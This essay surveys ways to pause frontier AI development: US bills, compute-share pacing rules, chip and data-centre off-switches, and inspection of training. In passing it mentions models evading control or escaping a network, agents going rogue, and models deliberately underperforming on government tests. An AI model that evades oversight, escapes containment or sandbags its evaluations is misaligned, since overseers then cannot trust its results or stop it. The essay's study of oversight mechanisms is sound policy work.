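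The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines risk narrowly. The definition covers only a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also requires that the model do one of three things: help with a weapon in a way that public sources don't, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The act defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending".

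This fits a finished model that evaluators have caught doing something alarming. It is much harder to make that finding about a model a third of the way through training. Fast automated research isn't on the list, so METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before would not be enough for an order. To pause the whole industry, the Secretary would need a separate finding about each developer's model.

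The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Another problem is that the Under Secretary may raise this compute threshold but not lower it, even though it will probably have to fall as algorithms improve.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds for harm are similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

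The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order. A judge deciding whether to grant an ordinary injunction must weigh both. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now, partly because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

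TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company later said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research. But a judge with no technical staff seems a poor choice to make the first decision in an emergency. Court review afterwards would protect the company nearly as well and cause less delay.

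Amodei's November essay points the other way. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants from a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal use and training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public".
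3. All frontier developers admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants the government to act through a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The power would extend to training, and "unacceptable" is a much lower bar than "imminent". But he doesn't define "unacceptable", and most of the dispute over a real bill would be about that definition. The fifth principle might not require any finding of danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds that block a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

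Amodei also says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. These positions are hard to reconcile with the draft Anthropic was showing legislators six weeks earlier.

### Stopping by statute

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would remove the need for a finding because Congress itself would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison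 for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The pause has no end date and could last a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took over its main powers a year later. An AI agency would also have to develop many of the rules it was supposed to enforce.

The permanent ban requires the government to show that a system counts as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Public models already match skilled people on many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products on sale today. A second definition, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of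 humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear but very hard to test.

A smaller bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems "deemed capable of causing 'catastrophic harm'", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That test depends on what a system can do, whereas the FRONTIER Act's test is whether the harm is close at hand.

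| Proposal | What the government must show | Who decides first | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing about any particular model for the pause; that a system meets the definition for the ban | Congress, then a new agency | All advanced development, until rules exist |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk from a particular model | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
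| Anthropic's October draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm, proved in court | A federal judge | Release or use |
| Amodei's principles | An "unacceptable risk", or capability that has outrun safety | The government, through an administrative process | Release, internal use or training |

The FRONTIER Act is the most usable of these for an emergency at one company. Only the Sanders-Casar bill would by itself stop the whole industry.

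None of them is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

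Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of each chamber, so a stop power probably needs a good number of Republican votes. That favours something like the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican sponsors.

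### Setting the pace without proving danger

All of these powers except a pause by statute require someone to judge a model dangerous. The AI Futures Project suggests four options for rules that depend mostly on things an auditor can count.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute for inference for outside customers. They could keep earning money but couldn't train anything. The project admits that they could still stockpile training data for later and look for more efficient ways to run models.

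The second option lets some research continue. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. It would then have little reason to hide capability work in that share, because its competitors would benefit too. The project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

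However, a fixed percentage doesn't limit absolute compute. For a company with a million H100-class chips, 5% is 50,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days at 40% of their peak speed. If the company doubled its chips, 5% of them could complete the same run in 29 days.

This is why the project wants the government to measure capabilities itself. Officials or their contractors would test internal models, preferably with some secret questions, and combine the results into an index. If the index rose too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on research tasks and reviewing the companies' work for signs of deception.

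The third option is to ban companies from using the newest models for AI research. They could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Amodei's speed limit is a milder version. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of a new model's horizon. A 90-day-old model has about 57%, and a 14-day-old model about 91%. Anthropic's present rule therefore hardly slows research, though it does give staff time to examine a new model.

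The fourth option is to limit risk directly, which the project considers the best approach if governments could do it well. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster by becoming safer. The project calls this number "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1% because it doubts that a much lower limit is achievable while China continues.

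Probably nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a factor of ten, so a company at 0.9% would be indistinguishable from one at 1.1%. METR's existing reports on frontier risk don't give a number. The compute shares are cruder, but an auditor can check them, so they seem the better place to begin.

### What readiness would look like

Legal authority would be of limited use without preparation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Most of the bills have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write the rules for licensing evaluators.

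A government prepared for a pause would have its own secure test facility, with enough chips to run a frontier model and no connection to the internet. It could test a model that had escaped its developer's network without giving it another chance to escape. The facility would also need protection against spies, because the weights of several companies' best models might pass through it.

A government prepared for a pause would employ people who can read training code. The job schedules, code and logs show what a cluster is doing, and the company's engineers shouldn't be the only ones who can interpret them. People with this skill can earn far more at AI companies, so the government might borrow them from evaluators or national laboratories in an emergency, with security clearances and contracts arranged in advance.

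Someone would also keep a list of contacts for every large data centre, including the owner, the tenant and an engineer on duty at night. Each site would need a way to check that an order is genuine. Otherwise a criminal or an AI agent could shut down a competitor's computers with a convincing fake email.

Then officials and companies would have to practise. American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with outside authorities every two years, and similar exercises for AI could start without a new law if companies agreed to take part. In one exercise, an evaluator might report at 6 p.m. that a model in training has broken into another company's network. The participants would have to confirm the report, reach the Secretary, deliver an order and prove by morning that the run had stopped.

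An exercise like this would probably turn up mundane but serious problems. The training run may share a building with a service that hospitals use, so it would be a mistake to start by cutting the power. The engineers may stop the run but delete the logs that investigators need. An order should therefore require them to save the latest copy of the model, isolate it and preserve the records. Saving the model also lets the company resume where it left off if the order proves to be wrong.

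The AI Futures Project recommends testing the rules in practice as well as running exercises, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20%. It also recommends choosing the auditors now and agreeing on exactly what they may see. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately, but all support a moderate trial to learn how to do it.

### State power, capture and lost innovation

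A president could use a safety order, or the threat of one, to punish a developer that had criticised him or to help one whose owner had given him money. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration has already targeted, which would explain why the company trusts judges more than the Commerce Department. In June, Amodei (2026) had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is usually best that governments don't use their grave powers too hastily.

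The FRONTIER Act deals with this through written reasons, short time limits, hearings and reports to Congress. Rules that apply equally to everyone also help protect against it. The AI Futures Project notes that a minimum compute share is hard to use against a single company, whereas a biased assessor can always defend a risk estimate as a judgement.

Neither protection limits the government's own activities. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a military AI project could apparently continue while companies paused. Anyone worried about concentrated power should want a pause to cover government projects too.

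The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which the companies end up controlling their regulator. The companies know far more about the technology than the regulator does, and they can hire away its best staff. Evaluators may be easier to capture than officials. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

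The FRONTIER Act would license only evaluators that showed they were independent of the industry, and Congress's own auditors would report on them every year. These are reasonable safeguards against the federal office becoming too friendly with the companies, but the bill would also bar states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incidents. If the safeguards failed, states could not make up for it. Amodei's proposal would instead set a federal minimum and leave states free to add stricter rules.

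The harm to innovation depends a great deal on what the order stops. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over a 45-day provisional order. If the company may use those chips to serve customers instead, it loses much less. The public loses any benefits the delayed model would have brought, in medicine for instance, and those are much harder to estimate.

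Companies also fear losing their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much by copying them. If that is right, a mistaken 45-day order would use up about an eighth of that year. An order against only one company would set the country back less, but that company could lose its place in the market, so it would fight the order much harder than a rule that also stopped its competitors.

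## Off-switches built into chips and data centres

When a government orders a company to stop training, the company's own engineers normally carry out the order. That is enough if the company obeys the law, but a thief with stolen chips won't comply, and a rival government may want more than a promise that training won't resume. Engineers have therefore designed off-switches that depend less on the owner's cooperation, although nobody yet uses the stronger ones to control AI training.

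Most of these designs use digital signatures, as location checks do, but with the roles reversed. The authority signs a message with its private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. The table starts with the simplest design and ends with the most powerful.

| Design | What the chip stores | Who can stop it | What happens when permission ends | If someone steals the controls |
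|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre shutdown | Nothing | The operator | Staff cancel the work or cut the power | The thief can shut down the site or restart it |
| Remote disabling | The authority's public key | The authority, by sending a command | The chip stops or slows when the command arrives | The thief can stop every chip the command reaches |
| Offline licensing | The authority's public key, the chip's identity and a record of used licences | The authority, by issuing no more licences | The chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out | The thief can issue unlimited licences |
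| Limits on links between chips | Nothing, or a list of approved partner chips | Nobody; the limit only prevents large clusters | Nothing expires | Small groups of chips can join into a large cluster |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A set of rules, the public keys of those who may change them, and a secret key of its own | Whoever sets the rules, from the owner to a group of states | The chip stops or falls back to basic rules | The thief can change the rules |

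### Shutting down a data centre

Operators can already stop a cluster in several ways. The software that assigns work to chips can cancel a training job in seconds. The operator can then withdraw the login rights of staff and AI agents so they can't restart it, disconnect the cluster from the network, and finally cut the power. Cloud companies can also suspend a customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this measure as ready for use because cloud companies do it routinely. But the customer can move to a cloud company in another country, and a developer that owns its chips has no account to suspend.

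Officials can't reliably stop a data centre by cutting off its grid power. Large sites have batteries and generators, and some produce most of their own power. A sudden shutdown of many sites could also damage the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a fault on a transmission line. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. An emergency plan should therefore stop the computing jobs first, then reduce the power in stages.

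The main weakness of an ordinary shutdown is that the owner can reverse it as soon as the inspectors leave. For a longer pause, inspectors could remove network equipment or seal the power supply, and return to check the seals. Barnett and colleagues gave data-centre-level controls their highest grade for technical readiness. These controls are crude, but they work on every make of chip and would be available on the first day of a pause.

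### Remote disabling

The simplest way to disable a chip remotely is for the authority to send it a signed stop command. But the chip's owner controls the building's network and can block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless the authority renews it.

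A stop command is still useful when the owner cooperates, for example if an AI agent has taken over some of a company's servers. Nvidia launched a product for this situation, Nvidia Sentry, in September 2026. According to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026), Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. CINA Radio's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that it can run on Nvidia's BlueField processors, which handle a server's network traffic separately from the AI chips. Despite the "kill switch" nickname, Sentry only isolates a misbehaving agent and gives no outside authority a way to turn off the chips.

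An authority could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that restrict an AI chip's access to its own memory. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. The extra circuits would take up a negligible part of the chip.

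In Ma and Forzani's simulations of Nvidia's older A100, slowing access to the L2 cache, a memory that the whole chip shares, cut the speed of generating text by 80% but hardly affected the processing of a long prompt. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt processing but hardly affected text generation. Ma and Forzani did not build a chip and simulated only inference, so the results may not apply to training on newer chips.

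Slowing chips also only delays a forbidden training run. If training slowed by 80%, a 29-day run would take 145 days, and the authorities would have to find the cluster and shut it down within that time.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing gives a chip a licence that runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. The chip checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection, and someone could deliver new licences on a memory stick.

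Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that could arrive as an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it. It works like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator signs a short file that contains the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles.
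3. The chip checks the signature and its own number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and then records it, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
4. The chip counts down as it works. At zero it stops until it receives another licence.

An allowance of 10^15 cycles lasts about a week on a chip running at about 1.7 billion cycles per second. A regulator could start a pause by issuing no more licences, but some chips would keep running for about a week, or longer if their owners had saved up unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its previous licence before they issue another.

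Shorter licences would make the pause take effect sooner but leave less time to fix a fault in the licensing system before it stopped legitimate work. If the danger required action within hours, officials would still have to shut down data centres directly.

Ansari describes a design from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip without a licence keeps 1% of its performance instead of stopping completely. At 1%, 100,000 chips do as much work as 1,000 at full speed, and could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. MIRI's draft agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, so the remaining performance would have to be lower than 1%, or the authorities would have to keep the chips in small groups.

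Two private keys protect this system. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could write valid licences for every chip. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's key, which signs the firmware, could install firmware that never checks for licences. If the regulator lost its key and had no backup, every chip would stop once its last licence ran out.

### Spreading the switch throughout the chip

Firmware gives only limited protection against an owner who can open up the hardware. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and performs it only while it has a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the parts of the chip they control.

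Each block generates a random number, the authority signs it, and the block adds to its allowance if the signature is valid. The allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off. The manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuit, so the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in a chip the size of an H100.

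Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more stolen chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious aim. Nobody could replace a permanent public key if someone broke the signature method, so he suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that don't rely on cryptography.

Under this design, the authority would have to sign an enormous number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each chip has 1,000 blocks and each block needs two licences a day. About 20 million chips, roughly the number of frontier AI chips in the world today, would then need about 463,000 signatures a second. People could set the policy but not examine each licence. The signing key would have to stay inside machines that run day and night, where it would be more exposed than in a vault.

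### Limits on links between chips

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If inspectors restricted the links between groups of chips, large runs would become much slower, but each group could still answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising and give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside.

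Suppose each group can send 1 gigabyte per second to other groups. Exchanging corrections to all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model once, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 33 minutes. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed of the fast links between H100s, it would take about two seconds. An answer to a customer is usually a few kilobytes of text, so the slow link would hardly delay it.

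Inspectors can impose such limits from outside by controlling cables and network switches, which Ansari rates as achievable in the near term. He considers it speculative to build the limits into the chips, so that each one exchanges data quickly only with approved partners. Since the chips don't rely on permission that expires, an intruder or a hostile government couldn't use the limits to switch them off.

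This method is becoming less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A single group of 128 H100s may also be enough for a smaller forbidden run, because it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days without any outside link.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

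The switches described so far apply to chips or clusters regardless of what work the chips are doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would let the authorities stop some kinds of work and permit others. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues to study the idea.

A flexHEG device has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing through and block work that breaks the rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both chips. If the enclosure detects interference, it erases the device's secret key and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

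The rules could, for example, forbid any training run above a compute threshold, or require a licence only for very large runs. The processors would attach to each result a signed record of the compute used to produce it. The next chip to use the result would add its own compute to the total, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by spreading a run across many chips. Hospitals and ordinary businesses could keep using approved models during a pause.

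The rules must also be able to change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might need an update about every three months, and that a device without one would stop working or return to a permanent set of basic rules. The basic rules might always allow small clusters or particular approved models, which would protect owners from a complete cut-off. But nobody could force an owner to install a correction to the basic rules, so an error in them might last as long as the chip.

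The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found four security devices on sale with the top rating under an American standard for tamper protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available. An expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) was more pessimistic, saying that security researchers had broken every protected module of this kind they had got hold of.

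Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to tell afterwards if someone has opened the enclosure, so it doesn't have to be impossible to open. International nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way. This could work well against a government that wants to cheat secretly while staying in the agreement, but it would do little against one that has decided to leave and doesn't care about being caught.

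Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use very precisely, but it is far from the full design. The tasks they list for developing a working version add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting final integration, and they estimate that development would cost $10 million to $100 million. That is very little by the AI industry's standards, but it excludes the cost of making and installing millions of devices. They guess that buyers would normally accept a 1 or 2% increase in data-centre costs, or 5% if regulation required it.

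### What current chips support

Nvidia's H100 already has several of the features an off-switch needs. When it starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, and it can reject older versions. It can prove its identity, and it has counters that record how many operations it performs. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documents that these features were enough for a basic form of offline licensing. He could not tell whether the chip had enough protected memory left to record its used licences, but if not, it could request a new licence each time it starts.

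The counters could also support a limit on total compute. Ansari calls them the cheapest way to measure a chip's work but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

Manufacturers would have to design security blocks, built-in link limits or an integrated guarantee processor into new chips. In his April 2026 review, Ansari gave built-in off-switches the second-lowest of four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues combine offline licences, compute caps and other controls into a "Compute Pause Button", though they too accept that the hardware parts are not ready.

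### How long a roll-out would take

A new mechanism protects nothing until people buy chips that contain it. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. Suppose the world's whole stock doubles slightly faster, every nine months, and that every new chip from a given date carries the mechanism. After t months,

protected share = 1 − 2^(−t/9)

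The formula assumes that growth is steady, the mechanism works from the start, and no old chips fail or are retired. Retiring old chips would raise the protected share. The last column of the table shows the result if the authorities could also add the mechanism to half of the old chips on the first day.

| Months after the first protected chips | Share protected, new chips only | Share protected if half the old stock gets a retrofit |
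|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 75% |
| 18 | 75% | 88% |
| 30 | 90% | 95% |

Manufacturers also need time to design the chips. If that takes 24 months, the unprotected stock first grows by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3. Even if design work began now, coverage would not reach 90% for 54 months, until the middle of 2031. Petrie and Aarne used a different method and reached a similar result of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allowed one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the older ones useless for frontier work.

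The percentages overstate how effective the roll-out would be. The unprotected stock would grow from today's total of about 20 million chips to the equivalent of nearly 130 million after 24 months. All of that computing power would still exist at 90% coverage, enough for more than a thousand simultaneous month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Old chips without off-switches matter less for export controls than for a pause, because each generation of frontier models has needed more compute and older chips gradually fall behind. A pause would keep the compute threshold fixed or lower it. The old chips would stay dangerous until they wore out, and better algorithms would make them more useful in the meantime. For years, the authorities would need inspections and a registry for old chips as well as off-switches in new ones.

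The result also depends on every manufacturer taking part. If only 70% of new computing power carried the mechanism, coverage could never exceed 70%, and it would take about 16 months to reach 50%. If the stock of computing power doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, coverage would take 60 months to reach 90%, though the unprotected stock would grow to only 2.5 times its size during a 24-month design delay. A moratorium on chip production would stop the roll-out, so anyone who wants both would have to install the mechanism first or rely on retrofits.

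A firmware update is the quickest way to add an off-switch to existing chips. Petrie's rough estimate was three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and up to a year for deployment. The stock of chips would grow about 2.5 times in a year, much less than during a two-year chip redesign. But the manufacturer has to write and sign the update, and the owner has to install it. Governments could make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. That would work on large companies, which always want more chips, but not on smugglers.

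A hardware retrofit could give stronger protection. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles the data that a server sends to other servers. They think this could happen in two to four years if the new card fits easily into existing systems. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such retrofit in less than two years. Owners would have to allow the installation, so a retrofit suits an agreement between willing governments much better than an attempt to control hostile owners' chips.

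### Who would hold the keys

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) observes that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the real authority. Several governments could share that power so that no single one holds it. The chip could require signatures from more than one of them, or each government could hold part of a single key that works only when enough parts are combined.

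The number of signatures required needs care, because governments stop the chips by refusing to sign a new licence when the old one expires. Suppose five governments share control. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, any one of them can prevent a pause by signing. If three must sign, any three can keep the chips running or stop them.

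No such middle position exists if the United States and China are the only signatories. If chips needed both signatures, each country could shut down the other's AI industry. If either signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running and the switch would not enforce anything. They would need at least one more party that both trusted, and finding one may be harder than developing any of the technology. Ansari lists shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when one party doesn't respond.

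### The backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor" that would let someone control them remotely. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20 during August.

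Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to software that customers choose to install and can control, so Nvidia's later products for tracking chips and isolating agents are consistent with his position.

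"Backdoor" is a misleading word for most of the designs in the technical papers, because a backdoor is secret. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open to inspection, with experts from different countries taking sample chips apart to check them. A licence also doesn't give its issuer access to the owner's data. But an owner who knows all about an off-switch may still object to someone else controlling it.

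Reber's warning about hackers is partly right. Nvidia already holds a key that can approve new firmware for its chips, so hackers already have a dangerous single target. Licensing would add a more serious weakness, because present chips keep working if Nvidia's servers fail, but licensed chips would eventually stop. An attack on the licensing system could interrupt hospitals, banks and everyone else who depends on AI. Backup keys in several places, and licences long enough to allow time for repairs, would reduce this risk but would also slow down a pause.

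Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept a foreign power's control over their chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could put off buyers even in allied countries. It recommends that several parties approve any decision to slow a chip or revoke its licence. A government could also configure the devices only to report violations. This would give nobody a new power to shut them down, but the government would then have to stop offenders by other means.

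The H20 case supports the fear that buyers would turn to other suppliers. China reacted strongly to features Congress had only proposed, and the Chip Security Act still doesn't direct officials to require a kill switch. If the United States put off-switches only in American chips, it would probably speed up China's efforts to replace them, and the replacements would have no switch. An agreement that covered every large manufacturer would avoid this problem. Under such an agreement, each country would want to inspect the other's factories as well as its chips, and neither would want to depend on a design it had not helped to develop.

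## Checking that training has stopped

A pause is easiest to check if every AI data centre is switched off, because inspectors can tell from an electricity meter that a building is idle. But that would cut off everyone who uses AI, and at $2 per chip-hour, idling the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $1 billion a day. Many plans therefore let data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors have to confirm that a busy site isn't also training a new one.

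The tools for checking that training has stopped aren't ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools "are what would let data centers turn back on".

An inspector who could read all the code and job schedules would usually find a forbidden training run, but operators have good reasons to refuse that access. A model with a trillion parameters may have cost billions of dollars to develop and fits on a single hard drive, and customers' requests contain medical records and trade secrets. An inspector working for a rival government could use the access to steal the model or the data. Engineers are therefore trying to let inspectors check specific claims without seeing either.

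### What an inspector can measure

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. During inference, small groups of chips work separately, with fairly little text going in and out. An inspector could detect the difference in several ways.

The chips themselves could report what they are running. A chip can sign a statement of which program and model it has loaded, much as it signs the reply to a location check. Nvidia's chips already have a feature, Confidential Computing, that can restrict a chip to code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden from both. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. China would also have to trust reports from chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's.

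A network tap, which monitors traffic on network cables, reduces this dependence on the chip's maker. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre, on either its external links or its internal cables. Taps on the internal cables could directly detect the heavy traffic of a training run.

Power meters are less intrusive but give weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to recognise training from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise it. They consider the method more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record the power use of known jobs.

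Slow links between groups of chips would also make a large training run impractical, and inspectors could impose them without seeing any code.

A chip's signed report could show that the model answering customers is the approved one, but only if inspectors trust the chip. Otherwise, they can rerun samples of the recorded work on machines that both sides trust.

### One request, from arrival to verdict

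*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most complete public design for collecting the samples. All traffic in and out of a data centre would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) developed and tested a way to re-run the samples. Suppose the two methods work together at a data centre that is allowed to serve only one approved model, and a customer asks that model to summarise a contract.

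1. The request reaches the data centre, which decrypts it and passes it through the gateway device. The device overwrites details such as timing and unused fields in the message's header, where someone could hide a signal.
2. The device calculates a hash of the request and sends only the hash to the inspectors. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no customer data has leaked.
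3. The model writes a 600-token summary, which leaves through the same device and gets its own hash. The operator stores the request, the summary and the random seed (the number that determined the model's random choices).
4. Some weeks later, the inspectors pick this hash at random. The operator must send the matching records to a secure verification facility, where the inspectors can't read them.
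5. Computers in the facility hash the records again. If the operator has altered even one character, the hashes won't match.
6. The computers run the approved model on the request and the summary together, and work out which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed.
7. They compare these tokens with the summary. If the disagreement is no greater than in honest runs, the request passes.
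8. The inspectors learn the result but not what the contract said, and the facility erases its copies.

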